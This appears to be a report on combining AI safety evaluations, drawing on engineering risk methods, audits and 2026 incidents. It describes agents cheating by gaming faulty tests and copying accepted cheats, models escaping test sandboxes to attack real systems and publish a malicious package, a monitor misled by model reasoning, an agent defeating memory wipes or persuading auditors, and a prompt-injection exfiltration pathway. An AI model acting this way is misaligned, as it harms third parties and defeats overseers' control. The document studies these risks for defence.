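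Several specialist organisations could form a consortium to do an audit, so that a body outside the developer would combine the results for the first time. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. This would help with cases like GPT-5.5, because a verdict on one set of safeguards would not automatically carry over to the next.

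It is harder to say whether auditors would be independent enough. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from such audits, and an auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, researching other ways to pay auditors, and giving a separate body the power to remove an auditor's accreditation. Investigators of the 737 MAX found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made safety decisions for the FAA, which is some reason to want all of these measures.

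## What have engineering risk methods found when applied to AI?

Researchers have applied three main engineering approaches to AI: probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and quantified models of particular cyberattacks. They have found plausible ways for safeguards to fail and shown where experts disagree most about the size of a risk. But most of this work only demonstrates the methods, and none of the three main projects claims to have changed a release decision or predicted an incident.

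### A PRA workbook for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turned PRA into a workbook for assessing general-purpose models. A reactor analyst can start from a list of equipment. An AI model has no such list, so assessors work through four kinds of "aspect" instead:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry or computer security
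- affordances, meaning what the system can use or reach, such as the internet
- impact domains, the parts of life that could suffer harm, such as public health or the power grid

For each aspect, assessors suppose that it becomes as strong as it plausibly could while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm would then be possible. They consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. For example, a system that plans very well but overlooks side effects might carry out a dangerous plan efficiently. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of aspects, because some aspects are more dangerous in combination. Knowledge of computer security, for instance, is more dangerous in a system with privileged access to a network. Specialists who each test one domain could easily miss such a combination.

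Assessors then trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm, working forward as in an event tree or backward as in a fault tree. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant looks things up in a company's documents. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. When an employee later asks a routine question, the assistant retrieves the document and follows its instructions to send confidential data to the attacker.

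Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of planting such a document within a year, the assistant has a 1 in 2 chance of retrieving it, and the assistant obeyed similar instructions in 30% of red-team trials. An assessor might estimate the likelihood by multiplying the three numbers, which gives 0.015, or about 1 in 67. If each true number were a third of its estimate, the likelihood would be 27 times lower, or about 1 in 1,800. The assessor also has to decide whether the red team's conditions were close enough to real use for the 30% to apply.

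Because of this uncertainty, the workbook uses broad bands. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and likelihood has nine, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors must record their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

The summary uses the highest risk level found, so that milder scenarios don't dilute a serious one. But it doesn't account for the number of scenarios, as a nuclear PRA does by adding their frequencies. A system with thirty independent ways to cause a disaster, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would get the same overall risk level as a system with only one such way, even though a disaster is nearly thirty times as likely in the first system. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so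 a careful reader could still notice the difference.

If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and keep the highest remaining estimate. The results therefore lean towards caution, which makes them hard to compare with an analysis that uses best guesses. Fire and earthquake estimates in a nuclear probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) have the same problem.

It isn't known how closely two teams would agree about the same model. Wisakanto and colleagues leave studies of consistency to future work and say results may not be perfectly reproducible. When they published, the workbook was an early version in initial user testing. Risk experts who reviewed it liked the way it breaks scenarios into steps, but suggested that assessors first do exercises to calibrate their judgement. Their feedback is useful for improving the workbook but isn't evidence that the risk levels are right.

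### STPA on a company's own AI agent

Simon Mylius applied STPA to a much narrower problem in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. The system is an imaginary AI company that lets an AI agent run research experiments involving secret code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, and the loss to prevent is the agent stealing the code. Mylius took the scenario from a safety case sketch that Korbak and others published earlier in 2025.

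The control structure has 14 elements, including people, software and AI models. A weaker model that the company trusts rates how suspicious the agent's work looks, and a human auditor inspects the suspicious cases. Software called a scaffold passes work between them and wipes the agent's memory between tasks. Another program reviews the agent's requests for files, and a safety team can shut everything down.

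Mylius listed 18 hazards, followed one of them (the agent sending sensitive data outside the company) and examined the ways each command could become unsafe. Four of the results show the range:

| Command | How it becomes unsafe | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team shuts down the agent | It acts too late after an attempted theft | Research leaders want urgent work finished, and the safety team can't overrule them |
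| The scaffold wipes the agent's memory | Some memory survives | The wipe has a bug, and nobody checks that it worked |
| The scaffold sends suspicious work to the auditor | The auditor approves malicious work | The agent has persuaded the auditor |
| The agent requests files | It uses them to keep notes between tasks | Small changes to permitted files attract no attention |

The last case is an example of an accident in which no part fails. The memory wipe works, the agent opens only files it is allowed to use, and the reviewing program applies its rules correctly. But the agent can still use those files to carry a plan from one task to the next, because the people who designed the wipe did not think of the files as memory.

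These scenarios add specific conditions to the safety case. For instance, it would need evidence that the safety team has the authority to stop urgent work and that someone checks whether the memory is really gone. Even a successful test of the monitoring software could not show that the team has this authority.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to STPA. Korbak and others did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is a fairly easy test. Nobody had a second team analyse the same problem with another method, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes. Like any STPA, the analysis also can't show whether a persuaded auditor is a bigger danger than a faulty memory wipe.

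Mylius recommends that AI companies try STPA on a real system, with one or two people recording what resources it takes and which new problems it finds. In a pilot on ordinary software at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of a service. According to Google's account, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if someone had done it at the start. The pilot was about keeping a service running, so it provides little evidence about how STPA would work on an agent that might try to deceive its overseers.

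### Why a test score is not a risk

The other large project comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that wants developers to estimate risk in numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. For example, Irregular's finding that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges does not show how many criminals would use such a model, whom they would attack or how much damage they would do. A company that adds safeguards when a score crosses a threshold also can't tell how much those safeguards lower the risk.

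Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five fields combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. Aviation, for example, bans catastrophic single failures and also sets a probability limit of one in a billion.

Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI. In one arrangement they describe, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The fixed requirements are harder to meet because developers train AI models instead of designing their inner workings, so they can't yet prove that a model will never do a particular thing. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI whose safety people can verify.

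The comparison shows that mature industries use both kinds of rule, but it is weaker evidence that risk modelling made them safe. Better materials, training and accident investigations also helped, and Touzet and colleagues call risk modelling only part of the explanation.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out how to get from a score to a risk. For a given type of cyberattack, they multiply four factors to estimate the yearly damage. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

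| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $54 million |

No factor rises by more than 50%, but expected damage nearly triples. A specialist who measured only the chance of success would miss much of the increase.

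The modellers divide an attack into steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it and encrypting files. They assume that the attacker must complete every step, so they multiply the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time once the previous ones have, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raised each step's chance to 90%, the attack would succeed 59% of the time.

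Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated the risk without AI from crime statistics, past cases and expert review. They estimated the effect of AI using two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

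No data connect success on these tasks to success in real crime, so the researchers relied on expert judgement to link them. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, they asked experts to estimate each factor, assuming that criminals had an AI able to solve a particular task and all the easier ones. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part.

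For each estimate, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again.

The researchers fitted a probability curve to each answer. A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplied the values to get the yearly damage. It repeated this many times to produce a range of results. An expert who overestimates one factor may overestimate the others too, so mixing values from different experts would partly cancel their errors and make the range look too narrow.

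Nine experts could not supply thousands of estimates, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

### How wide is the uncertainty?

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than with no AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task raised the estimates further. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, so a defence that only made attacks less likely to succeed would not address AI's other effects.

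The size of the increase is very uncertain. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase was in some cases more than ten times the AI estimators'. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, so two factors that are each 70% too low make the final answer eleven times too low.

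The human experts' average was also higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, because a few very bad outcomes pulled it up. The average alone does not show how much it depends on these outcomes. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extreme losses separately, because people find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

Some individual answers were odd too. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the starting figure without AI, apparently because they had ignored that figure. The AI estimators sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones.

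In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of the time. The AI estimators' rationale was that clumsy tools could hinder skilled attackers. But part of the decrease came from the AI estimators' ranges, which were narrower than those in the original estimates without AI and left out some of the worst outcomes, lowering the average.

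The risk models also assume that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders don't respond with better defences, which pushes the estimates up. They leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes the estimates down. The nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk of cybercrime, which is the figure someone deciding whether to release an AI model would most want to know.

The choice of benchmarks may be a more basic problem. The researchers had no suitable test of skill at deceiving people, so they had to use hacking tasks even for steps that depend on deception. Some experts objected that the task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. In a discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. SaferAI is now working to add evidence from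 simulated networks, records of AI behaviour and real incidents.

A critic in the same discussion guessed that it would be better to ask experts directly about the final outcome. This objection is serious because dividing a problem into steps adds errors as well as detail. But a model of the steps is more useful for deciding what to fix, since a single forecast of total damage would not show which step AI makes easier. Finding out which kind of forecast is more accurate would require comparing both with later events.

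### The charge of false precision

Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures anyway because experts who see specific numbers can find exactly where they disagree and correct the estimates, which is harder with words such as "significant". People can also notice when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a model predicted ten times as much damage and yearly losses did not change, the modellers would know they had to revise it.

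Wisakanto and colleagues respond to this criticism differently. They say they use broad bands to avoid "spurious precision", and they think a rough estimate with written reasons is a better basis for decisions than an unexplained opinion that something is plausible. Mylius avoids the problem by not using numbers, and argues that expert judgement expressed in words may suit AI better where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

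The argument for publishing numbers is good, but it works best for large errors. Data on cybercrime are poor and losses vary a lot from year to year, so a tenfold increase would probably be visible, but a 50% increase could easily go unnoticed.

SaferAI compares its work to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which was also a first attempt that invited criticism. That study's ranking of dangers held up better than its estimate of the overall accident rate, and Murray and colleagues likewise think their models are more useful for setting priorities than for predicting losses. But the reactor analysts had failure records for many pumps and valves, whereas in eight of the nine cyber models an AI estimated AI's effect, so its mistakes could change the ranking as well as the totals.

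### Work from 2026

More recent studies have focused on particular threats. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), John Halstead and Luca Righetti asked experts what would happen if AI that could help build worms became widely available. Worms are programs that spread from computer to computer and damage data. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled, and the median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

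Halstead and Righetti conclude that AI companies should test for this ability and consider safeguards if it appears. Even a risk model with rough numbers can help companies decide what to test, because that decision requires less certainty than deciding whether to release an AI system. But the sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

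The survey's estimates were for a specific year, so people can compare them with what happened, but one year would be a weak test. If the experts had estimated a 5% chance of a major attack without the new ability and a 15% chance with it, a year without an attack would be likely either way (95% or 85%).

GovAI's *Threat Modeling* collection also includes a July report by Matthew van der Merwe on the American power grid. Van der Merwe estimates that to be catastrophic, a cyberattack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Past attacks are therefore a poor guide to how likely such an event is, with or without AI.

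Developers have adopted some of the less numerical methods. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, several firms now use threat modelling, in which they map how attackers could use a model and then choose tests and safeguards to match. They also have to weigh the benefits to defenders, who can use the same capabilities to find and fix weaknesses. Threat modelling covers the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, what can happen, but a company can do it without estimating how likely any scenario is.

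There are fewer results to judge outside cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of human control as well, but had tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. They mention earlier work by Righetti on how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI enabled more science students to make a dangerous virus. Deliberate biological attacks are too rare for the historical record to confirm an estimate of how much risk AI would add, although the record can set an upper limit on today's risk.

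The strongest evidence for any of these methods would be an analysis, completed before an incident, that described how it would happen. Rolls-Royce came close to this in aviation when it used STPA on one engine control system and identified the same flaws that later shut down both engines on other aircraft. AI companies could produce similar evidence by recording their analyses before each release and having outsiders compare them with the incidents that follow.

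## What would a combined assessment of specialist AI evaluations contain?

A combined assessment would start from the ways a deployed AI system could cause harm and use specialists' test results as evidence about each one. This takes extra time and money, so it is worth doing only if separate tests miss something important. An experiment and a series of security incidents from 2026 suggest that they do.

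### Agents that cheat in teams

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams, where each could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

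The wording of the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no teammate's work to copy. A tester who included that sentence would have reported a cheating rate several times higher for the same model than one who left it out.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which would be an excellent result in a component test. But of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

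These rates may not apply to real teams. Vaid ran most of the experiments on one OpenAI model, planted the first cheat in most of them, and used only programming problems with a faulty test. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, testing one agent poorly predicted how several of the models would behave in a team. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work.

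### Tests that reached the real internet

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and says neither noticed until Anthropic searched its records in July.

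Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The hazard was at the interface between the two companies' work, much like the requirement that never reached Mars Polar Lander's programmers. But the other part of Anthropic's problem was how its models behaved once they got out of the test environment, and sealing that environment would only have hidden this behavior.

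Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It published a fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth incident and concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope and that contained both signs of being simulated and signs of being real.

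When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Both rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also acted this way only when they thought, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

### Benchmark scores as component tests

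*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of model performance, argues that benchmark scores, including those for safety and alignment, describe a component, and that good scores are necessary but do not establish that the system around the model is safe.

One example is an American healthcare model that used patients' past costs to decide who needed extra care. Black patients had less spent on them for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were, and it would have done so even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

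The paper also discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, but the organisations did not put that knowledge together and act on it. The example illustrates well what an integrator is for, but it is weaker evidence of how much integration helps, because the paper draws on well-known disasters and does not compare them with organisations that had similar habits and no accident.

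Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of much existing AI auditing, which they think people often carry out as a ritual without checking whether it reduces risk. A combined assessment could easily become a ritual too if it is only a compilation of the specialists' reports.

### Three abilities and one harm

A calculation with invented numbers shows what evaluators miss when they work separately. Suppose an AI system can cause a particular harm only if it can break into a laboratory's network, understand the biological data there, and work for a week without help. Three evaluators each test a different one of these abilities and report success rates of 10%, 20% and 10%.

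If success at each step is independent of the others, the system completes all three in 0.2% of attempts (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002).

But some attempts may be much stronger than others, perhaps because the user gives better instructions or pays for more computing time. Suppose one attempt in ten is strong and succeeds at each step 80% of the time. The other attempts must then do much worse to produce the same averages:

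| | Break in | Understand the data | Work alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attempts (1 in 10) | 80% | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Other attempts (9 in 10) | 2.2% | 13.3% | 2.2% | 0.007% |
| Average of all attempts | 10% | 20% | 10% | 5.1% |

The harm is now about 26 times as likely, but the three evaluators would report the same numbers as before. Given those numbers, the probability of harm could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Running each test more often would only measure the same three averages more precisely. Beta factors address the same problem for pumps, where the shared cause produces failures instead of successes.

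Testing the whole chain would help show whether the steps are independent. In 100 attempts at all three steps, the chance of no successes is 82% if the steps are independent, but only about 0.5% if one attempt in ten is strong. Evaluators who can't test the whole chain could at least record the instructions, tools and computing time behind each result, so that an integrator could compare results obtained under similar conditions.

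Evaluators often try to get a model's best performance, which makes this error smaller. If all three tested only strong attempts, each would report 80%, and multiplying those figures would give the right answer for a strong attempt. The integrator would then need to know how common strong attempts are.

### Seven practices to borrow

Each practice below has a precedent in aviation or nuclear engineering.

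| Practice | Engineering source |
|---|---|
| Agree on one list of hazards before dividing the work | Functional hazard assessment (FHA) in aviation |
| Keep a register of assumptions | Reviews of Boeing's assumptions about pilots after the 737 MAX crashes |
| Test one fixed version | The mismatch between the MCAS software that Boeing assessed and the version the FAA certified |
| Write scenarios that cross domains | Event trees in nuclear PRA |
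| Search for shared causes | Aviation's three checks on independence, and nuclear data on common-cause failures |
| Reassess after changes | Nuclear rules for licence changes, and criticism of aviation's changed-product rule |
| Give an integrator access and authority | The manufacturer's aircraft safety assessment and the FAA's power to withhold approval |

The hazard list has to come first because specialists otherwise tend to start from what they know how to test. The FAA's advisory committee later needed a new group to reconcile its specialists' criteria. A hazard list for AI might include "a model under test reaches outside systems", which concerns both the people who build test environments and those who study the model's behaviour. The integrator would record who is supplying evidence about each hazard. Blank entries may be the most useful because they show which hazards no one is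 supplying evidence about.

The register would record each assumption, who relies on it, and who checks it and when. "The test machines have no internet access" would have been an obvious entry. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only defence. It now asks outside organisations that test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, check that the task is solvable, and monitor the model as it works. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which would be false and may mislead the model if someone has left a connection open. The instruction would still apply in that case.

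Evaluators should all test the same fixed version of the underlying model, but they need to test it both without safeguards, to measure its abilities, and with safeguards, to measure how well they protect. They should state which configuration each result covers. Evidence from a similar product is a poor substitute for testing the model itself. Kroll and colleagues say Boeing cited the performance of MCAS on a military tanker as sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although the system differed in important ways on the two aircraft.

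### Combinations and shared causes

Nobody can test every combination of risks. Four domains can combine in 11 ways, counting pairs, threes and all four together, but ten can combine in 1,013. The integrator can use the hazard list to help choose the few combinations to test that could lead to serious harm. Some of these tests should involve several agents, as Vaid recommends. Anthropic says it is adding multi-agent settings, impossible tasks and runs of thousands of steps to its own alignment tests.

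The integrator should look for causes that strengthen several dangerous abilities at once, such as better instructions in the example above, and for causes that make several tests or safeguards fail together. When Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model's own judgement and the monitor therefore should not be counted as two independent safeguards.

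Evaluators can share suppliers too. Meta said a configuration error by the same testing firm had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) also counts an OpenAI incident and calls the firm a single point of failure. That description fits Anthropic and Meta better than OpenAI, whose models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. But a developer that reviewed only its own tests would have had trouble seeing that others depended on the same firm.

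### When should evaluators look again?

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing things such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change within days.

Mythos 5 is an example of why test scores alone are a poor trigger. Anthropic trained one version with exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries and another without them, partly because it suspected the exercises made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

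A rule requiring reassessment only after a large change in scores would have missed this. It would be better to reassess whenever safety training is removed, even if scores barely change. The integrator should also look at the combined effect of several small changes, which the 737 MAX process failed to do.

### Cost and secrecy

The direct cost seems manageable. METR (2025) said it could make good use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main areas of work, including regular assessments of the whole industry's loss-of-control risk. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. These figures cover one organisation and a limited set of risks, so a full combined assessment would cost more.

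Delay is probably a bigger problem. Two people spent three weeks testing just OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, while METR had only ten business days to evaluate Mythos 5.1. An integrator could save time by doing the hazard list and the slower parts once for a whole company, then updating only what a new model affects. Anthropic's risk reports and system cards already divide the work in roughly this way. But people may carry old conclusions forward without noticing that they no longer apply.

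Combining results also puts secrets in one place. The integrator might hold details of biological threats, unfixed security flaws and a developer's training methods, which would make it an attractive target. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

An integrator doesn't always need the most dangerous details. A biologist can report how often a model succeeded without passing on its instructions for making a pathogen. But the biologist must share the test conditions, because otherwise nobody can look for common causes.

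The public will often see less than the integrator does. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

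Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders who see only a verdict cannot tell whether the evaluator did a good job. The argument is strong when applied to alignment, where researchers still disagree about what the evidence means, but weaker for biological threats and unfixed security flaws, where publishing the evidence could cause harm. For those, Brundage and colleagues offer a reasonable compromise, in which the company's board and sometimes regulators see the full report and the public sees a redacted one.

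### Keeping disagreement visible

A single verdict can hide an important disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had in mid-July were low. But METR also thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An integrator who reported only "low risk" would have omitted this concern about the threshold, which was the part of the review most relevant to the next model.

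NUREG-1150 gave both earthquake estimates for Surry. An AI integrator could similarly publish each specialist's conclusion beside the combined one and explain any decision to overrule a specialist. Companies and critics could then quote whichever conclusion suited them, but they could do that with separate reports anyway.

### Who could be the integrator?

The developer is the obvious candidate to carry out the combined assessment because it has the most information and can delay a release. It also has the strongest reason not to delay, so someone else needs to check its work.

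METR probably comes closest to filling that role among outside organisations. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot covered only misalignment risks from AI agents used inside the companies, so it did not combine evidence from every domain.

METR's access has improved since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report to assess the company's argument. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it did not remove anything. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. However, METR also runs its own tests, so as integrator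 it would sometimes have to judge its own results against those of other specialists.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A large firm could provide more staff, but would depend on the developer's fees. An investigator who refuses payment avoids that dependence, but still needs the company's permission to see the evidence each time. Redwood Research, for example, took no money for an investigation of OpenAI's agents and received about 1,300 transcripts of their activity, but it would need OpenAI's permission again for another investigation. A consortium of specialists would need to make one member clearly responsible for the combined judgement.

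A government institute is another candidate, because a legislature could give it a right of access and the power to delay a release, both of which it now lacks.

The most practical arrangement would probably be for the developer to maintain the hazard list and the register of assumptions, and for an outside team with extensive access to check them and publish its own combined judgement. A government body would decide what happens when the two disagree. Aviation already works roughly like this, and the 737 MAX showed that the outside team would need not only the right to see the developer's documents but also enough time and expertise to question its assumptions.

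## Where does the comparison with aircraft and reactors break down?

A domain evaluation tests the whole AI model in one kind of use, so it is not really a component test like a supplier's test of an aeroplane's brake valve. A biologist and a hacking specialist both test the same model, much as one team might fly a complete aeroplane from short runways while another flew it through ice.

Once suppliers have tested every part of an aeroplane, the main remaining question is how the parts work together. But when four specialists test an AI model in four domains, they all test the same part of the deployed system. They may not have tested the filter that blocks dangerous requests, the program that monitors the model, or the permissions that determine which files it can change.

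Nuclear engineering is a closer match. Fire, flood and earthquake specialists each study the whole plant under one kind of threat and enter their results in one shared model. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. Such a model would have to show which safeguards stand between an AI system's abilities and each kind of harm, and what those safeguards depend on. Simon Mylius drew something similar for one imaginary company, and Anthropic's risk reports cover part of this in prose. But an outside specialist can't change one entry in either and see how the total risk changes.

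Evaluators could build a shared model if they agreed on its form. A harder problem is that several assumptions behind the engineering methods hold only weakly for AI.

### Can anyone list the functions?

Designers choose an aeroplane's functions, and pilots can't add new ones by asking for them, so the list in its functional hazard assessment (FHA) is long but finite. By contrast, people give a general-purpose model tasks that its developer never considered, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

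The best reply is to list harms instead of functions, since there are far fewer kinds of serious harm than kinds of task. Reactor analysts still have an advantage, because almost every large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and they can work backward from that one event. An AI-assisted epidemic and an AI-assisted blackout have no such event in common.

A company can also restrict a product to one job, such as sorting insurance claims. An FHA of that product is feasible, but it would not apply to the same model in another company's product.

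### Does the system divide into parts?

Engineers design an aeroplane's parts and write down how they connect. Those documents can be incomplete, as the loss of Mars Polar Lander showed, but investigators could at least trace that failure to a missing requirement.

Training sets the billions of numbers inside an AI model, and nobody designs them one by one. Touzet and colleagues, who favour using engineering methods, acknowledge this difference and quote a report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which compares current understanding of these models to that of "growing brains or biological cells" rather than aeroplanes or power plants. No drawing shows which part of a model stores knowledge of chemistry and which part determines whether that knowledge appears in its answers, so an analyst can't list how each part might fail.

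The system around the model does have parts that people designed, such as filters, monitors, memory and access controls. Engineers can draw a fault tree for these parts, with the model as a single box. The tree would show what happens if the model does something dangerous and the monitor misses it, but it could not show why the model would act that way.

### Failure records and the 3,000 bad cases

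Nuclear analysts have decades of reports on pumps and valves. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor writes that safety engineers usually have years of historical data and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. The comparison appears in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI.

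Records of ordinary use could fill some of this gap, but a developer would need a great many of them. Suppose a developer examines 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with a model and finds nothing dangerous. By the 3/n rule for tests without failures, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 uses are dangerous. If people use the model 10 million times a day, about 3,000 of those uses could still be dangerous.

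That figure is an upper bound, and the true number might be zero. But it holds only if reviewers recognise every dangerous case. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to 6,000 a day. Lowering the bound to one dangerous use a day would take 30 million clean transcripts, even with perfect reviewers.

A popular AI service would produce 30 million transcripts in three days, whereas testing one unit to aviation's strictest limit would take hundreds of thousands of years. AI developers therefore have more data, and they can use other AI models to read it, but their failures are harder to recognise. A pump that doesn't start is easy to notice, but a harmful answer about a virus may look like help with homework, and any harm may happen months later without anyone connecting it to the conversation.

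### Can safeguards be independent?

Aviation and nuclear engineers can't make two pumps perfectly independent, but they can remove many shared causes of failure and estimate the effect of the rest.

Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. A monitor built from the same model may also miss the same problems. Even models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their independence is as hard to prove as that of the separately written programs Butler and Finelli discuss.

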